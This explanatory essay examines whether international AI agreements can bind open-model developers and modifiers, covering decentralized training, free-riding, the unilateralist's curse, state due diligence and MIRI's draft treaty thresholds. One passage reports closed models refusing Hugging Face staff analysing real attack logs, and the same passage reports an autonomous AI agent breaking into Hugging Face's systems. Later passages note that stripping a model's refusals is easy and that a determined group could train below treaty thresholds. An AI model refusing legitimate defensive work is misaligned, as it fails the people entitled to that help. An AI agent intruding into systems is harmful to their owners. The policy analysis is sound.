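Newspapers and researchers often use "decentralized training" for two situations, and Kryś and colleagues propose separate names for them. In *distributed* training, one organization coordinates computers in several places. In *decentralized* training, community members contribute the computers and no central body coordinates them.

The leading companies have started to spread training over several sites because few places can supply enough electricity for the largest runs. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses "decentralized" broadly, for a plan that is distributed by Kryś and colleagues' definition. The plan describes a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts from 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The fibre network would add less than 1 percent to the cost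 of building the data centres. NVIDIA has already tested training across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Such a run would give inspectors more buildings to visit, but the company's executives could still make a promise covering all 23. There would also be few companies to approach. Researchers quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* estimate that only about a dozen own enough data-centre capacity to train a leading model, even when they combine several sites.

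Only decentralised training in the strict sense would have no principal, and Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system had fully achieved it. The 2026 runs did not fully achieve it either. For each run, a company wrote the software and decided how the run would work. These companies also depend on investors for much of their money. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the best-known start-ups in the field had raised a total of about $145 million by mid-2025.

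Pluralis had the most contributors and kept close control over them. It used a server called the Authorizer to choose which machines could join. The server could also check that they ran unmodified software, and it gave each a temporary credential. Pluralis could expel a contributor by refusing to renew the credential. Only the company's own machines averaged the updates, because a contributor might disconnect halfway through. Avraham and colleagues write in their introduction that no single entity orchestrates the system, but later acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized". They hope to remove the company's role in future.

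Anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B, but a program called a validator scored participants' updates and selected work from at most 20 of them for each round. Participants earned tokens from Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI-related computing and has a separate section, or subnet, for each project.

In April 2026, a month after the model's publication, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly controlling the network and of punishing the company by cutting off its token payments. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), three people hold the keys needed to upgrade Bittensor, and Dare said Steeves effectively controlled all three. Steeves replied that he had no power to stop the payments. He said that he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's subnets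 and that this affected the payments just as any other holder's sale would. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) adds that he did not answer the claim about the keys.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much power Steeves had. But even by his own account, a large investor in the network can reduce a project's income by selling tokens, and a project's future depended on a quarrel between two people. Their names were known, so a regulator could easily have worked out whom to contact.

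A lasting promise would have been harder to get. TAO Daily's *teutonic is live* reports that Steeves relaunched the subnet on 13 April, four days after Covenant AI announced its departure, and promised a model with a trillion weights. In the new system, called Teutonic, contestants independently train the current best model further. If a contestant's version predicts text better by a clear margin, it becomes the new starting point for everyone. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* records 2,163 such contests between June and August 2026, of which challengers won 203. The result was a model with 10 billion weights, a hundredth of the promised size. If Covenant AI had promised a government in March to limit what it trained on the subnet, that promise would not have bound the people using the subnet in May.

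A fully decentralised system would have no such company to call. Kryś and colleagues describe a design in which computers would find one another, divide the work and use cryptographic proofs to check that each had done its share. If one failed, the rest would continue. The software's programmers would be identifiable at first, but they might have no way to stop a run once others had started it.

### Who could negotiate

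Today a government could negotiate with nearly every important base-model developer, including small ones such as Open Athena. It could also talk to the companies behind the decentralized runs of 2026. Pluralis, for example, could agree to check who its contributors are or to keep its models below a certain size. But its code is public, so another group could run the same system without agreeing to either.

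Modifiers, by far the largest group, have nobody comparable.

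## When one non-signer is enough to undo an agreement

Nobody can sign for the people who modify open models, and some of them might publish what an agreement forbids. Whether this would defeat the agreement depends on its aim. The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. Some AI capabilities are dangerous once anyone publishes a model that has them.
2. Many actors can publish such a model.
3. No agreement can bind some of those actors.
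4. So an agreement among the rest fails.

The argument has a gap, because an actor nobody can bind may still choose not to publish. The conclusion follows only if at least one such actor will probably publish and a single publication would defeat the agreement's purpose.

### How much harm one publication does

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how a model with an expert's knowledge of virology could help people with little training engineer a catastrophic virus. Nobody could recall such a model after its release.

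For less extreme capabilities, the harm depends on what people can already get. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so one more publisher at that level would have given attackers little they could not already download.

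Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this point into a formula. Suppose a developer keeps a model private, and a group of outsiders finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, for example by stealing the weights or downloading a rival's model. The chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publication helps the group only in that case, so its expected gain is:

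gain after t years = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is the model's usefulness to the group. In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, publication gives skilled attackers 39 percent of the model's full usefulness and defenders 50 percent. Casual attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model, gain nearly all of it. If defenders found substitutes faster than skilled attackers did, defenders would gain less from publication. Commey chose these rates for illustration, so they don't show whether a real model is safe to publish.

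People defending against cyberattacks sometimes need open models. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open model they ran on their own machines. This is one case, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen.

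A published model may also be too large for most people to run. Moonshot published Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights in July 2026, but recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips. The claim that one publication is dangerous is therefore most convincing when the capability is new to the public and helps attackers more than defenders, and the model runs on hardware that many people can afford.

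### Free-riders and people who cannot promise

Some actors stay outside an agreement because they would rather let others bear the cost. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, examined when people with a shared interest find it worthwhile to pay for it themselves. Often they do not, because they benefit whether or not they contribute. Economists call this free-riding. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies the idea to AI. A company pays for its own safety measures while everyone shares the benefit, so each has a reason to leave the spending to others.

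A free-rider could make a promise and keep it, and other countries can give it reasons to do so. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. Since 1990 it has also compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying. Anomaly (2009), reviewing a book by the economist Scott Barrett, contrasts the treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Kyoto's limits applied only to the 38 wealthiest countries, so more than 150 others had a reason to free-ride. Trade restrictions explain only part of the difference between the two treaties, because replacing the ozone-damaging chemicals was also much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels.

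Being unable to commit is a separate problem, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats it as one. Even a company that wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to maintain its safety standards unless an outside party enforces the promise. A government can enforce a registered company's promise, but scattered modifiers have nobody to make one on their behalf.

One remedy for free-riding does not help here. Olson described "privileged" groups, in which one member gains so much from a shared good that it will provide the good alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might act this way on AI safety. A rich state could pay for safety research that everyone uses, but withholding its own models would not stop someone else from publishing one.

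States often enforce agreements by threatening to stop cooperating if others do. Barrett gives an example in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Suppose the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes. If either resumes polluting, the other will too, so both have a reason to comply. The threat becomes less credible as more countries join, because carrying it out harms everyone who made it. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved for a simple model that such threats can sustain full cooperation only among a "small" number of countries. The maximum depends on the problem, and ranges from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

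This kind of threat would not work on modifiers. If companies responded to a forbidden upload by publishing their own models again, modifiers would have more models to work with.

### Sums, best efforts and weakest links

How many outsiders an agreement can tolerate also depends on how the participants' efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules. If N actors contribute x₁, x₂, …, x_N, the amount that everyone enjoys may be:

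- **the sum of efforts:** x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N
- **the best single effort:** the largest of the contributions
- **the weakest link:** the smallest of the contributions

Suppose three countries contribute 10, 4 and 0. The result is 14 under the sum rule, 10 under the best-effort rule and 0 under the weakest-link rule. Cutting greenhouse gases follows the sum rule, so a treaty can work without a small emitter such as Monaco. Inventing a polio vaccine followed the best-effort rule because the whole world could use the result of one successful effort. Eradicating a disease follows the weakest-link rule because any country where the disease survives can reinfect the others.

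Success is still possible under the weakest-link rule. The world eradicated smallpox even though some poor countries could not afford to eliminate it alone. International assistance of about $98 million helped them, and eradication was worth about $1.35 billion a year, according to Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. But those countries had governments that could accept the money and organise vaccination.

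Hirshleifer also showed that free-riding does less damage under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and more under the best-effort rule. Someone who neglects the weakest link loses the benefit along with everyone else. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed the pattern in experiments. The pattern is less reassuring for AI because it assumes that everyone wants the shared good, and a modifier who thinks a model should be public does not see its release as a loss.

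Barrett later added "mutual restraint", a category for goods that depend on countries not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applied it to governments that might race to build superintelligent AI. Mutual restraint can survive a violation if the harm grows with the number of violators. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, but other countries did not gain them as a result. Once a model's weights are published, anyone can download a copy, so a limit on releases is much closer to the weakest-link rule.

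| Possible agreement | How efforts combine | What one capable non-signer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt | Weakest link if nobody must train the model; closer to a sum if the aim is slower progress | Train the forbidden model, given enough chips |
| Limit on releases | Weakest link for each new capability | Make the capability available to everyone |
| Safeguard standard | Sum for casual misuse; weakest link for determined misuse | Supply an unprotected model to people who look for one |
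| Incident reporting | Mostly a sum; sometimes best single effort | Keep its own incidents secret |

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed a halt to the development of superintelligence. It accepts that one reckless project outside the agreement could nullify everyone else's caution, because it believes a single badly controlled superintelligence could cause human extinction. Many researchers dispute that belief. The reckless project would need a very large number of advanced chips, so one person modifying a model on a rented computer could not break the halt. The group proposes controlling the supply of these chips, since only a few companies can make them or the machines that produce them.

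Scattered developers can undermine a limit on releases much more easily, because uploading a file takes no special equipment. Once one person has published a model with a new capability, the signatories' restraint no longer keeps that capability from the public. Their restraint may still limit how many such models there are, how easy they are to use and how good they become.

A standard that required every published model to refuse dangerous requests would work better against casual users than skilled attackers. Skilled attackers can remove the refusals or find a model without them. Casual users often take whatever is popular and convenient, so each developer that complies makes misuse a little less likely. Commey's model also includes the loss to legitimate users whose requests the safeguards block.

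Non-signers weaken incident reporting least. Each report adds information, and a single report of a new kind of attack can warn everyone. The exception is an incident known only to a party that does not report it. When SARS broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, and other countries lost time to prepare. If an incident involves a modified AI model, the victim or the company hosting the model can often report it even if the person who modified it does not.

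### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why some actor not bound by an agreement will probably decide to publish, even if everyone means well. Suppose several people can each take an action that would affect everybody, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. If it would be harmful, most of them may see this and hold back. But one person who overestimates its value is enough to cause the harm, and the more people there are, the more likely it is that someone will overestimate it. In 1859, for example, a landowner named Thomas Austin released a small number of European rabbits in Australia, expecting little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

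*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar error in auctions, the "winner's curse". The winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and a person acts if their estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16 percent chance of acting by mistake. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 percent.

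The same calculation applies to publishing a dangerous model. If each of N independent actors publishes with probability p, each holds back with probability 1 − p, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. So:

chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.05 and five actors, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. With 100 actors it is 99 percent. If a campaign persuaded those 100 to be much more careful, cutting p to 0.01, the chance would still be 63 percent. Reducing it to 5 percent would require a p of about 0.0005, or one in 2,000. These values of p are illustrations, since nobody knows the real ones.

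Real developers do not decide independently, because they read the same test results and talk to one another. Suppose the 100 actors belong to five groups of 20, and each group follows one leader. Only five separate decisions remain, so at p = 0.05 the chance that at least one actor publishes falls from 99 percent to 23 percent. If all 100 instead relied on a single safety test with a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing the model, the chance would be 5 percent. Contact between developers could also raise the risk, if some publish because others refuse.

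Developers also differ in ability and willingness. If each actor has its own probability, the formula becomes:

chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

If 95 of the 100 actors lack the skill or hardware to make the dangerous model, their probability of publishing it is zero. The other five, at 0.05 each, again give a 23 percent chance that at least one publishes. Suppose instead that 99 actors would never publish and one certainly would. The average probability is 1 percent, the same as in the example that gave 63 percent, but publication is certain. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to the risk unless we also know roughly how determined the most capable ones are.

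The curse is a reason for restraint only if the action really is harmful. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many people who defied their contemporaries turned out to be right. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among colleagues with access to them. A reply titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Even if unilateral action has done more good than harm overall, we can infer little from that about a particular model that would help people make a biological weapon.

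National laws can prevent one person from deciding for everyone within a country, but Bostrom and colleagues note that the same problem remains between countries. The country that judges the action most favourably is the most likely to allow it. Requiring all signatories to ratify a treaty before it takes effect creates the opposite problem, because one overly pessimistic government can block an agreement that would have benefited everyone.

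### Modifiers depend on base models

The strongest objection to the pessimistic argument is that most developers who modify existing models cannot create a new frontier capability without a stronger base model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for models with published data and training methods as well as weights, warns that organisations relying on other developers' releases may reach a "dead end" if the releases stop. These organisations could keep using and retraining the last version, but might be unable to rebuild it with different data or a different design.

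This dependence would help an agreement on releases. If the couple of dozen organisations that train most open-weight models stopped publishing stronger ones, thousands of modifiers would have no stronger model to start from. For a new frontier capability, N would be the number of developers able to train a model that has it. There would be only a handful, and unlike the modifiers, they could all sign an agreement. Suppose there are five, each with a 5 percent chance of publishing such a model. The chance that at least one does is 23 percent. If signing cut each developer's chance to 1 percent, the chance that at least one publishes would fall to 5 percent.

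Companies might not want to stop publishing their models. Commey points out that publishing a model can attract users, undercut a competitor's product and set a technical standard, while other people suffer most of the harm from misuse. The last company still publishing would probably gain the most. But the free-riders here are a few known companies, and governments can offer them something in return for stopping or threaten penalties.

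Modifiers would keep everything published before such an agreement took effect, so it could hold back only more advanced capabilities. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its tests from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

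The number of capable actors, N, would also grow over time. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that better algorithms and hardware will make projects outside an agreement harder to prevent, though it does not estimate how quickly. If a model costs $100 million to train today and the cost of matching it falls by two thirds every year, matching it would cost about $1.2 million after four years, which many more organisations could afford. If N rose from five to 100, the chance of publication at p = 0.05 would rise from 23 percent to 99 percent. The risk would grow even if N stayed at five. If each developer had an independent 5 percent chance of publishing every year, the chance that at least one had published after five years would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72 percent. A limit on a fixed capability would therefore probably only delay publication.

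Finally, people who modify a published model can sometimes make it more capable. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that improvements after release, such as fine-tuning on virology papers, can take a model well beyond what its developer saw in safety tests. It does not measure how large these gains are, and retraining does not always produce them. INTELLECT-2, for example, seems to have performed worse than the model it was retrained from. Removing a model's refusals is much easier than adding knowledge of virology, and may be all an attacker needs to do if the base model already has that knowledge.

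## What states can promise for people under their jurisdiction

The usual reply to the problem of developers without a representative is that the governments of the countries they live in can sign a treaty. States promise one another that nobody under their jurisdiction will do certain things, and each state then makes those things illegal at home. National law would apply to a student who fine-tunes a model whether or not the student agreed to it, just as the ban on nerve gas applies to individual chemists who were never asked to consent.

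Governments have promised for decades to pass laws that bind people under their jurisdiction, and some took many years to pass them. International courts have had to decide what a state owes other states when a resident breaks such a law.

### Laws against private chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties, all states. But private people can make chemical weapons too, as members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo did when they produced the nerve gas sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

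*Article X* (Pearson and Sims, 1999) reproduces Article VII, the part of the Convention that deals with such people. Each state must forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything that the Convention forbids to states, and must pass penal laws to enforce the ban. It must not permit such activity in any other place under its control. It must also apply its penal laws to its own nationals anywhere in the world. States must help one another with legal assistance, and each must name a national authority that other governments can contact.

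The Convention leaves the punishment to each state. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, accepts either criminal or administrative penalties. Pearson and Sims show how far national laws can differ under the similar treaty on biological weapons. British law allows life imprisonment for a violation, while Belgium's 1978 law set a term of eight days to one year. An AI treaty that also left punishment to each state could make the same upload a serious crime in one country and a minor offence in another.

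Carrying out the Convention also takes routine administrative work. In the United Kingdom, the national authority handles declarations, inspections and licences under a 1996 law, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

Many states were slow to pass their laws. In November 1998, about eighteen months after the Convention took effect, only 40 of the 119 parties had told the OPCW what they had done to implement it, and 18 had extended their penal laws to nationals abroad. By July 2025, 166 of the 193 parties had reported a law, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Of these, 130 had laws covering all the basic measures, and 132 parties had laws that fully covered their nationals abroad. The other 27, which had been parties for up to 28 years, had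 reported no law, although 25 of them had told the OPCW about a draft.

These figures come from the states themselves, and only 9 of the 27 answered the OPCW's latest questionnaire. They also show only that a law exists, not that the police enforce it.

States have found it harder still to keep their laws up to date. In 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added several groups of nerve agents to the list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the change took effect for all of them in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW knew of only 82 states that had implemented it. Rules on AI would need revision much more often. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a suggestion that governments revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. If each revision needed approval from 193 legislatures, most countries would always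 be enforcing an old one. A national law that refers directly to an international list avoids some of this delay, and some countries already handle chemicals that way.

### Security Council Resolution 1540

A state can stay outside a treaty, but it cannot opt out of a binding decision of the United Nations Security Council. In 2004 the Council used this power in Resolution 1540, which requires all states to "adopt and enforce appropriate" laws against non-state actors having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (quoted in WorldECR, *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’*, 2022). The resolution defines non-state actors to include any individual acting without a state's lawful authority, so a similar resolution on AI could cover a person who modifies an open-source model alone.

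States had six months to send a first report on what they had done. More than twenty years later, 185 had sent one and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee (2025), the Council body that monitors the resolution. A report may describe plans rather than working laws, so the count is weak evidence of enforcement. The committee can help a government write an action plan, but these plans are voluntary, as Security Council Report (2026), a group that follows the Council's work, points out.

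A resolution of this kind for AI would solve the problem of states that refuse to join. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States could each veto it, and in 2026 the US government opposed binding global rules on AI.

### When a state answers for private conduct

If a resident publishes a model that the state's law forbids, other governments will want to know whether the state has broken its promise. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily.

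Under these articles, a state is responsible for what its officials and agencies do. It is normally not responsible for what private people do, with two main exceptions. Private conduct counts as the state's own if the person acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. It also counts if the state later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, had ruled on both kinds of case before the Commission finished its work. In 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The court found that the initial attack was not Iran's act, because nobody had shown that the militants were acting for the state. The occupation became an act of the state when Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to prolong it. In a 1986 case about Nicaragua, the court held that the United States had financed, trained and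 armed the contra rebels but was not responsible for everything they did. For that, the United States would have needed effective control of the particular operations.

If an intelligence agency hires a programmer to remove a model's safeguards, the removal is the state's act. If a government merely gives grants to open-source AI projects or praises open models, it does not become responsible for each release. Most people who modify models have no link of either kind to a government, so a state can be in breach only through its own failure to act. In the Tehran case, Iran was responsible for the first attack on this basis, because it had a duty to protect the embassy and its officials did nothing.

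### What due diligence demands

Due diligence is a state's legal duty to take reasonable measures against harm by private people or companies under its jurisdiction. The fullest explanation of this duty came from a question about deep-sea mining. A private company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters needs a state to sponsor it. The Pacific island state of Nauru had agreed to sponsor one, but feared that an accident could leave it with costs it could never pay. Nauru prompted the International Seabed Authority to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, what sponsoring states are responsible for.

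The Chamber answered in 2011 that a sponsoring state must do its utmost to make the company comply but does not have to guarantee compliance. The state has to pass laws, supervise the company and enforce the rules. If it has done this and the company causes damage anyway, the state is not liable. The Chamber acknowledged that there might then be nobody to pay for the damage, and suggested a trust fund to cover such cases.

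The Chamber also held that the standard rises with the risk of the activity, and that measures adequate today may become inadequate as knowledge improves. It refused to set a lower general standard for poor countries, because companies could then choose the sponsor with the weakest rules.

In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the ICJ applied similar reasoning to climate change. It found that all states, including those outside the climate treaties, must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state can breach this duty by failing to regulate the emissions of private companies. Because the breach is the state's own failure to regulate, nobody needs to show that the companies acted on its behalf. The court called the standard stringent but said that what it requires of a state depends partly on that state's means.

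Advisory opinions carry great authority but are not binding. These two also concern the environment, and it is unsettled how far the same duty covers harm from software. The ICJ's 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case offers a broader basis. The court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Under that rule, a government would be in a weak position if it learned that a resident was distributing a model built for attacks on foreign hospitals and did nothing, but it would have a good defence if it had no way of knowing.

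States can therefore promise to legislate, watch for violations and act on what they learn. They can also guarantee results in a treaty, but they seldom do, and courts do not readily interpret words like "ensure" or "prevent" as such a guarantee. This is a serious limit for an agreement that a single publication can defeat, because the forbidden model could spread even if every state kept its promise in full.

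### A draft treaty, clause by clause

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) proposed halt on superintelligence as a full treaty text with commentary. The halt relies on control of advanced chips. Only states would be parties, and each would have to prohibit and prevent the listed activities by anyone within its jurisdiction, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

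Article IV limits how much computing can be used for training. The treaty defines training to include fine-tuning, and any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as "post-training", which has a lower limit.

| Activity | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Marin's 535-billion-weight model, about 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | Covenant-72B, 4.8 × 10²³; Pluralis-8B, 2.6 × 10²² |
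| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | A 70-billion-weight model retrained on more than about 240 billion tokens |
| Any training below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Orion-100B's two-day run, 7 × 10²⁰ |

For a training run in the monitored range, the state must hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computing power needed before training starts. American and Chinese inspectors must be at the site and approve the run in writing. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the book companion website If Anyone Builds It, is milder, treating 30 days without a reply as approval unless the international agency asks for more time.

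Under Article II, anyone who develops AI beyond these limits without permission is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence. A hobbyist would be unlikely to cross the lowest limit, 10²² FLOP, by accident, because reaching it takes 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a week, and those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Article V requires states to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility. Each state must submit a register of these chips' locations, types and serial numbers within 120 days and update it every 90 days. Smaller sets may stay where they are. But chips in different places count as one cluster if their owners link them to work together, so volunteers could not avoid registration by training a model from separate homes. Some participants in decentralized runs would exceed the limit on their own. Covenant-72B required at least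 eight B200 chips per site, equal to about 18 H100s by Nvidia's published speeds.

The limits on chips and on training leave a gap. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, the largest unregistered cluster would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is long enough to discourage most people. But it would take only about 73 days to reach 10²³ FLOP, the threshold for the ban on further training. A determined group could therefore break that ban using only unregistered chips.

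Article VIII restricts research that could make the other limits useless. In Scher and colleagues' version, this includes decentralized training methods that would allow people to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. The website's version covers all distributed or decentralized training methods, as well as methods designed for consumer hardware. An international body would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor. States would have to stop people from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing banned research. Constitutional protection of speech might prevent some states from doing this.

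The long list of forbidden kinds of help is meant to stop people from splitting a project between countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states would have to stop the part that takes place on its territory.

Scher and colleagues concede that states cannot feasibly stop people from using models that are already public. They estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many with open weights. They think states could still prevent large modifications to these models, because such modifications need many chips.

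### A modification below the thresholds

Most modifications are not large. Take someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens, which is roughly the text of a thousand books. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, this takes:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Monitoring begins at 10²² FLOP, about 240 times the compute the job needs, and the ban on further training begins at about 2,400 times. Sixteen H100s would finish the job in about 45 minutes under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for their own estimates. It would cost less than $100 at rents of a few dollars per chip per hour.

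This modifier would need about 24 billion tokens to reach the monitored level, but removing a model's refusals takes far fewer.

Other proposals would not cover the run either. Scholefield and colleagues compared the compute thresholds in several proposals for international agreements, which ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the lowest is about 24 times too high to cover the run. A threshold low enough to do so would also cover a lot of ordinary work by students and small companies, nearly all of it harmless.

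States could instead count the computation used to train the original model. Training the 70-billion-weight model may have taken about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so any later change to it, however trivial, would exceed the limit. Someone modifying it to write better recipes would need the same permission as someone modifying it to write computer viruses.

This is consistent with the purpose of MIRI's draft, which is to prevent superintelligence. Forty-five minutes of fine-tuning would probably contribute nothing to building one. The draft also has no article that forbids publishing a permitted model. But governments that worry about the misuse of open models, as the American and Chinese governments reportedly did before their May 2026 summit, could not simply adopt these thresholds.

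### Certifying countries instead of projects

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter arrangement in which an international organisation would certify countries rather than companies or training runs. It would check whether each country has and enforces adequate AI rules, and leave licensing and inspecting developers to the national regulator.

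The US aviation authority similarly assesses whether a foreign government supervises its airlines properly. If the government fails the assessment, none of its airlines can open new routes to the United States, even those that are safe. This gives the airlines a reason to press their government for better supervision.

Under Trager and colleagues' plan, certified countries would refuse to import products that incorporate AI from uncertified countries or export specialised AI chips to them. MIRI's draft also denies chips to non-members, but it puts American and Chinese inspectors inside members' data centres. Certification requires less of governments that distrust foreign inspectors. It also involves checking whether a country enforces its rules, which the OPCW's count of national laws does not measure.

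If a country lost certification, a company that wants to sell abroad would lose a lot, but a modifier who gives files away would lose almost nothing because there is no sale to block. The threat of losing certification could therefore influence modifiers only indirectly, by making their government care enough to supervise them. Trager and colleagues also suggest a compute threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues. A country could therefore keep its certificate while thousands of its residents modified models far below that level.

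### One model in four countries

Suppose a company in China publishes a model with 70 billion weights after testing its safeguards. A student in Brazil fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of attack code and uploads the result to a host in the United States. Someone in Indonesia downloads it and uses it to lock a Chicago hospital's computers.

Suppose also that all four countries have joined a treaty that bans publishing or hosting any model that gives practical help with breaking into computer networks. Each state would then have different obligations.

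| Person or company | State | What the state must do | When it breaks its duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | China | Require tests before publication | If it has no such rule or ignores violations |
| Modifier | Brazil | Outlaw the upload and investigate it | If it learns of the upload and does nothing |
| Host | United States | Make the host remove the file | If it leaves the file up after a warning |
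| User | Indonesia | Outlaw the attack, then investigate and prosecute | If it shelters the attacker |

China has probably met its duty, since the company tested the model and the student made the dangerous change later. The case would be harder if the company had known that a few dollars of fine-tuning could turn its model into an attack tool. China might then have to require tests of the model after fine-tuning as well.

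The American government can act fastest, because it can order the host to remove the file the same day, although downloaded copies will remain. American investigators also need Brazil to provide records and Indonesia to make an arrest, and such requests often take months. Even if all four governments do their part, none of them owes the hospital anything. The hospital can only sue the student and the attacker, who may have no money.

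Small changes to the story would change these duties. If Brazil had stayed outside the treaty, the student would not have broken any treaty-based law there. The American government could still warn Brazil about the upload and argue that, once warned, Brazil had to act under the general duty of due diligence, but Brazil could dispute that. If the student were a Chinese citizen and the treaty had a clause like the one on nationals in the Chemical Weapons Convention, China would also have to make the upload a crime under its own law, though it might wait years for a chance to arrest the student. If Brazil's intelligence service had ordered the work, the upload would be Brazil's own act.

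MIRI's draft would require very little in this scenario. If the Chinese company had trained its model before the treaty, the model would be legal. The student's run would be too small to require reporting. The draft has no rule about hosting a legal model or about using one to attack a hospital, which existing criminal laws would have to cover.

### Detection, unwilling states and intrusive policing

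A national law restrains people only if they fear that someone will notice a violation. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find data centres with 100,000 H100s and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect finding them to be quite difficult below 100. The student in Brazil needed at most 16 H100s for less than an hour, and could rent them under a false name from a company with thousands of honest customers.

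Publishing a model is easier to notice than training one. A modified model does little damage to the public while it stays on the developer's disk, and once the developer uploads it for others to find, officials can find it too, though they still have to connect a username with a person. A law against publishing certain models would therefore be easier to enforce than a law against training them, but officials could usually act only after the first copies had spread.

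Detection will also get harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²² FLOP today would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ in five years, the same as the student's run. This is why they want to restrict research on better training methods. The estimate also suggests that any fixed threshold will stop being useful within a few years if that research continues.

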